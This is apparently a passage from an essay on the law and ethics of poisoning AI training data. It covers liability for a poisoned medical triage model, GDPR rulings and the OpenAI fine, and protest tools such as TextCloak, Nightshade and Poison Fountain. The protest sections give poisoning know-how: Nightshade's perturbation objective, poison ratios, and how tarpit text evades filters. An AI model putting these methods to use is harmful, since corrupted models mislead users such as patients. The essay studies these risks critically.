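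The poisoner knew that the notes were false and is the most to blame. But an anonymous contributor may be impossible to find and probably couldn't pay for the patient's care. If only the worst wrongdoer were legally accountable, the patient would often get neither an explanation nor compensation.

The curator didn't know about the false notes but knew that strangers could contribute. Checking contributors' identities or looking for clusters of unusually similar notes might have caught the attack. It would be harsh to make volunteers pay for an injury caused by a dataset they gave away with a clear warning. They should still be able to explain how they accepted contributions, and to warn everyone who downloaded the data once they learn of the problem.

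The developer chose the dataset, had access to every note and made money from the result. It could have run filters, asked physicians to check a sample, and compared the model's error rates for different groups of patients. If it measured only overall accuracy, it skipped an easy comparison that might have revealed the problem.

The hospital couldn't see the training data, but it could have compared the system's error rates across groups of patients. That check would have revealed the effect of the false notes, so a hospital that skipped it has little excuse. It would have a better excuse if the poison had been a backdoor. The hospital also decided how much to rely on the rating, and could have had a nurse look at every patient rated "not urgent".

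Table: what each party knew and could have checked before the missed emergency

| Party | What it knew | What it could have checked | What it should be able to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoner | That the notes were false | Nothing; the harm was intended | Why it added them, if anyone finds it |
| Curator | That strangers could add notes | Contributors' identities; clusters of similar notes | How it accepted notes, and whom it warned |
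| Developer | Which dataset it used, and how open that was | The notes themselves; errors for each patient group | Why it trusted the dataset, and what it tested |
| Hospital | How the system performed locally | Errors for each group on recent cases | Why it relied on the rating |

The developer seems to have the strongest duty to check the training data, since it has the data and the means to examine it, and could spread the cost over all its customers. A check by the curator could protect more people, because many developers may use the same dataset, but unpaid curators may lack the money for one.

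### What European law requires during training

The GDPR places most of its duties on the *controller*, whoever decides why and how to use personal data. A hospital is normally the controller for its own notes, and a developer for the web pages it collects. The regulation's accountability principle requires controllers to be able to demonstrate that they comply. A regulator can therefore find a violation because a company has no record of its reasoning, without proving that the reasoning was wrong.

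Several of the duties affect training:

- **Legal basis.** A controller needs one of six legal grounds for using personal data. Asking everyone on the web for consent is impractical, so developers usually rely on *legitimate interest*. They have to identify a lawful interest, show that they need the data for it, and check that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it.
- **Information.** Controllers have to tell people that they are using their data. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, a developer can publish the information instead.
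- **Accuracy.** Personal data has to be accurate, and people can demand corrections. A false note that a poisoner attaches to a real patient's name would be a problem under this rule as well.
- **Access.** People can ask whether a controller has data about them and get a copy.
- **Erasure.** People can have their data deleted in certain circumstances, for example if the controller used it unlawfully. A developer can delete a record from its training set much more easily than it can remove the record's influence from a model.

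A model can violate the accuracy rule even if the training data was correct. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) mentions a Polish complaint by the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik after ChatGPT invented biographical details about him.

An additional rule bans the use of health data and other special categories of data unless an exception applies. Anyone who collects billions of web pages will pick up some of this data. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* notes that a strict reading of the ban would make large-scale training permanently unlawful.

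### Whether a model contains personal data

These duties clearly apply to a training set that contains personal data. They apply to the finished model only if the model itself contains personal data, and European authorities have disagreed about that.

Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that a language model stores no personal data, so keeping a copy of one is not regulated processing. Its reason, quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024), was that a trained model "lacks the necessary direct, targeted association to individuals". On this view, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation*, people can still demand access, correction or deletion, but only for a system's inputs and outputs. For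 example, a patient could ask a chatbot company to stop showing her diagnosis, but not to change the model.

Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) take the opposite view in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, arguing that a model memorises some of the personal data in its training set, so the GDPR continues to apply after training. Germany's federal commissioner, the BfDI, also differs from Hamburg in emphasis. When it announced a consultation on AI models, it stated that these models can reproduce personal information word for word (BfDI, 2025).

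The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a position between these two in Opinion 28/2024 (EDPB, 2024). It concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, and that authorities should judge each case separately. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of extracting the personal data it was trained on, or of getting that data through ordinary questions. The assessment must cover every method that somebody is reasonably likely to use.

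The board's test fits the evidence better than Hamburg's general rule. Models can output real phone numbers from their training data, and it makes no difference to the recipient whether the model stored the number as a separate entry. An encrypted patient list also contains no readable names, but it is still personal data for anyone who has the key. A general rule that all models contain personal data would also be wrong, since some models memorise very little and others can output only "urgent" or "not urgent".

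However, *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment* warns that documenting a model's anonymity under the case-by-case approach may be extremely difficult or too expensive. The approach can also give duties to people who are badly placed to carry them out. For example, a hospital that downloads a public model containing personal data may become responsible for strangers' records that it cannot find. Hamburg's rule avoids this problem but leaves those strangers with no rights over the model file.

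The disagreement also affects what happens after unlawful training. Hamburg considered that violations during training do not make later use of the model unlawful. Under the EDPB's approach, if an unlawfully trained model still contains personal data, a hospital that deploys it should have made an appropriate check of how the developer built it. If the model is truly anonymous, the earlier violation should not affect its use. The board did not require the hospital to repeat the developer's work, but a hospital that never asked about the training data would have little evidence of a check to show a regulator.

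### The fine on OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first to penalise a company over the launch of a generative AI product. It opened its investigation after press reports of a fault on March 20, 2023, that let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other users' conversations. Ten days later it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italians' data. It suspended the ban in April, after OpenAI offered to cooperate, and ordered a series of changes.

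In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI 15 million euros and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It found that OpenAI had not shown that it identified a legal basis for training before using personal data. It also objected to the company's privacy notice, its lack of age checks, its failure to notify the Garante of the March fault, and its failure to run an earlier campaign the Garante had ordered.

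A court in Rome annulled the Garante's entire decision on March 18, 2026. The judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), whose reasons became public in May, concerned only whether the Garante had the power to decide the case. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with an establishment in an EU country deals mainly with that country's authority. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. On February 15, 2024, three weeks after the Garante formally opened its case, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its establishment. The judge ruled that the Garante should then have transferred the case to Ireland.

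The Garante had argued that Ireland took over only continuing violations, and that Italy could still punish those that had ended. It had divided its own case in this way and sent part of it to Dublin. The judge rejected the distinction, relying largely on a 2019 opinion by the European Data Protection Board. She reasoned that authorities would otherwise have to decide what kind of violation had occurred before they knew whether they had jurisdiction. She also noted that other countries' authorities had handed over their files.

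The judge examined only one of OpenAI's ten objections. She did not decide whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training, whether its privacy notice was adequate or whether the fine was too high. The judgment therefore did not clear OpenAI, and it gives other developers no guidance on whether their training is lawful. She ordered each side to pay its own legal costs because the questions were new.

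Lawyers disagree about what happens to the accusations against OpenAI. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), ADVANT Nctm says the case file "merely changes hands" and expects the Irish authority to deal with it. Christakis and Monga, in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), doubt that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment there. If they are right, a company could launch a product in Europe without an office, then open one later to stop every pending national case. Their example is the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating.

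The gap probably exists for the failure to report the March 2023 fault, which ended within days. It matters less for the legal basis of training if OpenAI still uses European personal data, because Ireland can examine the company's current practices. The ruling came from a single judge in a court of first instance, and PPC Land reported in June that the Garante could still appeal to Italy's supreme court.

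The Cross-Border Data Forum reports that the fine was the only final decision by any European authority on ChatGPT's launch. But regulators achieved some changes without fines. Within weeks of the Italian ban, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt out of training and introduced an age check. In 2024 the Irish authority persuaded Meta to delay training on Europeans' public posts for almost a year. It also took X to court, after which X agreed to stop using such posts to train Grok. The companies had to explain themselves and change their conduct, which is most of what Bovens's definition requires, but these agreements did not establish what the law requires of later developers.

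### Training as a legitimate interest

EU lawmakers may settle part of the question before any court does. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws, including the GDPR. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed on its negotiating position on October 21, 2026.

According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the new Article 88bis would let companies use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without asking for consent. They would still have to weigh that interest against the interests of the people concerned, provide safeguards and respect people's right to object. Many developers already rely on legitimate interest, so the article would mainly give a disputed practice a firmer legal basis.

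The position includes a narrower exception for health data and other special categories, which would allow such data in a training set only if the company had not set out to collect it. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that were technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. The exception would cover, for example, a stray medical photograph among billions of pictures. But it could discourage companies from looking for such photographs, unless the final law requires a search.

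Supporters expect the package to simplify compliance. The Irish minister Thomas Byrne said it would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation" (quoted in White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). There is also a good argument for legal certainty, because if nearly every large model depends on a legal basis that might fail in court, cautious companies will hold back while others take the risk.

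noyb, a privacy group led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, calls the article a "digital expropriation". noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that it would cover people who have never been customers of an AI company, and things they wrote online decades ago. It expects the largest American companies to benefit most, because they hold the most data. It also argues that the promised safeguards add nothing, since the GDPR already contains them.

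noyb goes too far in describing such use as automatically lawful, at least if KIberblick is right that companies would still have to weigh the interests on both sides. But it is right that the right to object offers little protection here. A person has to know that a company has her data before she can object, and most people in a web-scale training set have no way of finding out. An article that depends on people objecting would work much better if they could search the training data.

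The Council's position is not yet law. In April the member states still opposed adding such an article, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the October text, although noyb lists Germany among the text's supporters. The European Parliament expects to agree on its own position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council and the Commission. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Parliament's political groups were still far apart in early October.

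### Who pays for a poisoned product

Data protection law is of limited use to the patient with the ruptured appendix, because her complaint is about an injury. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) may help her more. It expressly includes software and covers products that companies put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026. The 1985 rules still apply to older products.

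The directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The patient would have to show that the triage system was defective and that the defect harmed her, but not that the developer was careless.

The directive largely prevents a developer from avoiding liability by arguing that a criminal tampered with the training data. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the third party's role does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. The directive's introduction gives the example of someone exploiting a security weakness in a product. The developer can try to recover the money it pays from the poisoner, but it bears the risk of never finding them.

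This rule applies only if the product was defective, and the developer has other defences. It can argue that the defect probably did not exist when it released the system. That argument would fail for the false notes, because they had corrupted the model before release. It might succeed if an intruder altered the hospital's copy afterwards, unless weak security or a missing update under the developer's control had made the attack possible.

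The developer could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence depends on the state of knowledge in general, so a developer cannot rely on its own ignorance. It would be weak for errors that comparing patient groups would have revealed, but stronger for a well-hidden backdoor. The directive lets member states exclude the defence in some circumstances, so the outcome could depend on the country.

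The patient may struggle to prove that the system was defective, since she has no access to the model or its training data. Once she has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. Disclosure could give her experts more information about the training data than any public summary does. When a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that she has shown to be likely.

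The curator would probably not have to pay. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and it does not treat information as a product, so a dataset of notes would seem to fall outside it. A company that builds a commercial system from free material can still be liable for the result. If the hospital trained its own triage system, it could count as the manufacturer, because the definition includes someone who develops a product for their own use. A public hospital might argue that this was not a commercial activity.

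The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data files. It does not cover a privacy violation alone, so a patient whose diagnosis leaks from a model would normally have to claim compensation under the GDPR and show that a violation of it caused her damage.

### Orders to delete a model

Fines and compensation do not remove the data's influence from a model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to delete models as well as data.

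In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica to destroy the personal information it had obtained deceptively from Facebook users, along with any algorithms derived from that information. The FTC also alleged that Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, had misled users about face recognition and kept the photographs of people who closed their accounts. In a 2021 settlement, the company agreed to delete those photographs and the face recognition models it had trained on users' pictures. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay 1.5 million dollars and destroy any models built on data that its app for children had collected without parental consent.

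Deleting a model prevents a company from keeping the benefit of data it had no right to use. It also avoids the difficulty of proving that unlearning has worked. But these models had narrow purposes. The Everalbum and WW orders were also settlements, so neither company tested the limits of the FTC's power in court.

European authorities may have a similar power. *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment* notes that, under Opinion 28/2024, they can order a developer to delete a training set or even the model. Such an order would be reasonable for a triage system trained on stolen patient notes if the developer could rebuild the system from lawful data in days. It would be hard to justify for a general model used by millions if the violation concerned one patient's photograph among billions of pictures. The order would also not affect copies of the model that other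 people had already downloaded.

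## Poisoning as protest and self-protection

Some people who object to the use of their work in training corrupt the data themselves rather than wait for a court or a regulator to act. They want a company that copies the data to gain nothing from it, or to lose by it. An artist can try to make her pictures useless for training, or harmful to any model trained on them. Other protesters have no work to protect, and write falsehoods or faulty code for crawlers to collect.

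Poisoning seems to be a small part of the protest against AI. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, searched 931,640 Reddit posts and found 3,312 about concrete actions against AI, such as blocking crawlers or detecting machine-written essays. Of these, 4.6% concerned data poisoning, although the researchers separately counted tools that alter images, and their keyword search missed many actions described without naming a tool.

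### Text that teaches the wrong lesson

An *unlearnable example* is a training example that its owner has altered so that a model learns little of use from it, while people can still read or view it normally. Huang and colleagues introduced the idea for images in 2021. The usual method gives the model a shortcut. If a hospital added the same harmless phrase to every note labelled "urgent", a model trained on stolen copies could get the labels right by recognising the phrase, without learning any medicine. It would do badly on new notes, which lack the phrase.

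In July 2026, *TextCloak* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to the questions and answers that developers use for fine-tuning. A language model rewrites the questions but not the answers. During training, this model proposes several rewrites, and a program fine-tunes a stand-in model on each one and measures the stand-in's errors on clean questions. Rewrites that cause more errors receive a higher reward, with a penalty for changing the meaning or sounding unnatural. The data owner is solving the same two-level problem as an attacker.

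Table: accuracy of one public model, Qwen3-8B, in the TextCloak experiments

| Test | Before fine-tuning | After training on the original text | After training on the protected text |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 78.7% | 91.9% | 37.7% |
| Medical exams (MedQA) | 63.6% | 67.3% | 41.2% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 74.0% | 80.2% | 72.9% |
| Mixed subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 36.3% | 49.1% | 39.9% |
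| Reading comprehension (RACE) | 76.6% | 89.3% | 83.8% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 20.7% | 38.5% | 34.5% |

The protection lowered the model's scores by 17.7 percentage points on average, but "unlearnable" describes few of these results well. In the last three tests, the model still did better than before fine-tuning, so a company that took the protected text would have gained from it. On school science and medical exams, the model did far worse than before fine-tuning, so the text was harmful, not just useless. The protected text also undermined training on other people's data. When only 20% of the training examples were protected science questions and the rest were clean ones from a similar collection, accuracy fell from 91.2% to 40.8%.

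Much of the protection survived paraphrasing and several other cleaning methods. However, Zhao and colleagues ran these tests themselves, and only on fine-tuning with at most 1,200 examples. The results provide little evidence about whether the method would protect a novel or a blog that a developer uses in pretraining.

They suggest protecting clinical records in this way. Human and machine judges rated the rewritten text almost as useful as the original (2.91 against 2.99 out of 3), but the judges saw only 20 examples from each dataset. A hospital would want much stronger evidence that rewriting had not changed any recorded symptoms.

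A simpler approach targets the copying of text rather than the training of models. TechSpot's *This free font can trick AI scrapers into swallowing gibberish* (2026) describes ShieldFont, which is meant to let people read a page normally while scrapers collect nonsense. A blind visitor's screen reader could also read out the nonsense unless the website provides an alternative.

### Nightshade

Nightshade is a tool for artists, designed to damage image generators (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023). It builds on the observation that even a training set of hundreds of millions of pictures contains relatively few of any one thing. In a collection of 600 million captioned images, only about 0.1% of the captions mentioned a dog.

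The tool makes a change δ to a picture of a dog, x, chosen to solve

$$\min_{\delta}\;D\bigl(F(x+\delta),\,F(x_a)\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert<p$$

Here x_a is a picture of a cat, F turns a picture into the list of features the generator uses, and D measures how far apart two such lists are. The limit p keeps the change too small for people to notice. The altered picture still looks like a dog and has an accurate caption, but a generator trained on it learns to associate "dog" with the features of a cat.

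Shan and colleagues updated Stable Diffusion XL, a public image generator, on 100,000 clean images plus a small number of altered ones. When they included 100 altered images aimed at one concept, 85% of the model's pictures of that concept were wrong, and the damage spread to closely related words. When they poisoned 250 concepts with 100 images each, the model's pictures of everything became poor, but this took 25,000 altered images, a fifth of the total if the update again used 100,000 clean ones.

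The number of altered images needed grew in proportion to the clean data, at about 2% of the clean images related to the concept. Clean pictures of dogs counteract the altered ones, whereas clean data doesn't counteract a backdoor because it doesn't contain the trigger. At the same ratio, altering the concept in a collection with 600,000 clean pictures of dogs would take about 12,000 altered ones. No single artist could make that many, but a coordinated group might. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days.

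In tests by Nightshade's makers, filters that wrongly flagged 10% of clean images caught fewer than half of the altered ones. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, later trained a program on publicly available examples to recognise and remove the changes. According to the University of Cambridge, it detected Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy and removed the protection. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) found that ordinary image-editing models, given a simple text prompt, could strip a range of protections, and warns that many such schemes offer "a false sense of security".

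Shan and colleagues argued that Nightshade would help artists even if developers learned to detect it, because developers would then leave the altered pictures out of training. That would be true of developers who can only detect the alterations, but those who can also restore the pictures have no reason to leave them out. Artists can't easily respond with a better tool, because strangers may already have copies of the pictures they posted.

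### Poison Fountain and r/poisonai

Poison Fountain, which launched in January 2026, gives website owners links to hide in their pages. A crawler that follows them collects a nearly endless supply of code with deliberate errors. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes the project's aim: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Its anonymous members, who reportedly work for large American AI companies, consider machine intelligence a threat to humanity and think it is too late for regulation alone to stop it.

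Zhang and colleagues tested whether this code would get past a developer's filters. They found faults such as broken logic or misused functions in 66.5% of the samples, yet 93.6% of the samples passed a public pipeline for cleaning code, compared with 95.0% of real code. They also tested *tarpits*, programs that trap crawlers in endless generated pages. A trivial change in punctuation raised the share of tarpit text that passed filtering from 16.4% to 91.9%. These filters evidently check a document's form and not whether it is correct. Running the code would catch some of the faults but would take far more resources.

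Some of this material has already reached training data. Zhang and colleagues found 564 documents from such tools in Common Crawl, and one tarpit page in FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset. Earlier experiments planted a backdoor with 250 documents, but those documents all taught the same response to the same trigger. Poison Fountain's errors vary, so they should act more like attempts to degrade a model generally, which require a noticeable share of the training data. A single month of Common Crawl holds more than two billion pages. The study measured what survives filtering but not its effect on models, so there is still no good evidence that Poison Fountain has damaged a model.

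The evidence that the Reddit group r/poisonai has affected AI training is no better. AdNews reports that the group had 46,000 followers by August 2026, seven months after it began. Its best-known success, a false story that Donald Trump had died of rabies, probably reached AI systems through a web search rather than through training.

### The argument from self-defence

The argument for poisoning as self-defence is that companies take people's work without consent, other remedies fail, and the harm from poisoning falls on whoever took the work. The media researcher Thomson defends poisoning along these lines, as a response to an intrusion on the "fundamental moral rights" of artists and users, and compares it to make-up that defeats face recognition.

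The premise about consent is convincing for an illustrator who posted her work for people to look at and told crawlers to stay away. It is less convincing as a complaint about all automated copying. Tori Noble, writing for Techdirt, points out that journalists, researchers and the Internet Archive also depend on crawling public pages. More importantly, the premise doesn't apply to the rabies story or to Poison Fountain's code, because their creators intended them to be taken.

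The other remedies are weak. Shan and colleagues note that obeying an opt-out is voluntary in practice and that outsiders have no reliable way to detect violations. Legal cases in Europe have been slow and inconclusive. But this justifies poisoning only if poisoning works better. It does little for an artist if a developer can strip it off, and it can't remove her work from models that have already learned from it. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, accepts that people can manipulate models in this way but doubts that doing so amounts to resistance against the exploitation of creative work. That seems right about pranks on search engines, but it is too harsh on Nightshade, whose makers want to make unlicensed data risky enough that companies pay for a licence.

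### Who bears the harm

The weakest premise is that the harm falls on whoever took the data. Shan and colleagues themselves write that Nightshade changes a model's behaviour "for *all* users", not just for the company that trained it.

How much users suffer depends on whether anyone notices the damage before release. If a new image generator draws cats when asked for dogs, the developer will probably see this in testing, keep the old version in service and pay for another round of training, so the cost falls on the company, as the argument requires. If a new coding model makes subtle mistakes slightly more often, the developer may release it and harm whoever relies on the resulting software, which might include a hospital that has never trained a model on anyone's work. Protesters who want their material to get past filters have to make it look ordinary, which also makes the damage harder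 for users to spot.

Poisoning would also affect developers other than the ones protesters have in mind. A large developer can afford to run suspicious code or to build a cleaning program like LightShed, but university groups and small developers often use public datasets such as FineWeb unchanged. Poisoned pages turned up in public datasets partly because outsiders can search those datasets. Private datasets may contain just as many, but the largest companies are still the best equipped to remove them.

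Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI* (2026), an essay by three researchers at Monash University, makes a broader case that poisoning can be civil disobedience. It compares poisoning to Rosa Parks's refusal to give up a bus seat and to sabotage by workers, and argues that poisoning might be justified if it protects people's rights, jobs or elections. This argument applies even if the poisoner's own work wasn't taken, so it could cover Poison Fountain. The essay quotes the philosopher John Rawls, who saw civil disobedience as a public act by people prepared to accept the legal consequences. Hidden links and anonymous engineers fit that description poorly, though an artist who openly uses Nightshade comes closer.

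The essay also mentions hotel workers who put salt in the sugar bowls. The guests, not the owner, would have tasted the salt. The essay admits that poisoning has a similar problem, because people trust AI systems too much and may believe the corrupted answers. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* likewise warns of "a huge risk of collateral damage". A protester could reply that a few bad answers now would teach people to trust AI less, but that uses the people who are misled as a means of teaching everyone else.

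On this premise, altering one's own pictures is much easier to defend than inventing medical advice or supplying faulty code, because poisoned pictures usually make a model produce bad pictures, which its users can see and discard.

### What a notice changes

A website can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to skip. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, an add-on that puts Poison Fountain's links into internet forums, lists the poisoned pages in that file by default. Crawlers that obey the file never collect those pages, so the poison reaches only companies that ignore it or get their data from someone who did. The forum's owner can turn the exclusion off, and then crawlers that obey the file may collect the poison too.

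A notice affects who is to blame for the copying. A forum user's comment on the add-on includes a standard notice from Cloudflare, a website security company. The notice forbids training and reserves the owner's rights under EU copyright law, which generally allows automated analysis of published works unless the owner has reserved these rights. Such a notice may therefore make the copying unlawful in Europe. A developer who ignored it could hardly complain that the data was bad, and one who used a program to strip the protection from an artist's pictures could not claim to have missed her objection.

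A notice does much less to excuse the poisoner for harm to other people. In 1971 the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld damages against the owners of an empty farmhouse who had rigged a shotgun to fire at intruders, even though they had put up "no trespassing" signs and the injured man had broken in to steal. A software bug is usually far less serious than a shotgun wound, but the person it harms may not have trespassed. A patient whose hospital uses faulty software never saw the notice and could not have obeyed it. The poisoner shares responsibility for that harm with a developer that failed to check its data, and neither one's fault excuses the other.

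Notices also cover less than people may assume. The Cloudflare notice allows search, forbids training, and separately bars several AI companies' crawlers, but it does not cover AI systems that fetch a page to answer a question. A search tool that repeated a false story from a page with this notice might therefore not have violated it. The notice can also get lost when an archive copies the page and a curator passes the text on, unless somebody records it with the copy. Members of r/poisonai can't set crawling rules for their posts because they don't run the site.

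The most useful notice would state that the pages contain deliberate errors. If developers believe the notice, they will leave the pages out of their training data. An artist who only wants her work excluded therefore has good reason to post one, but someone who wants to damage the model has good reason not to.
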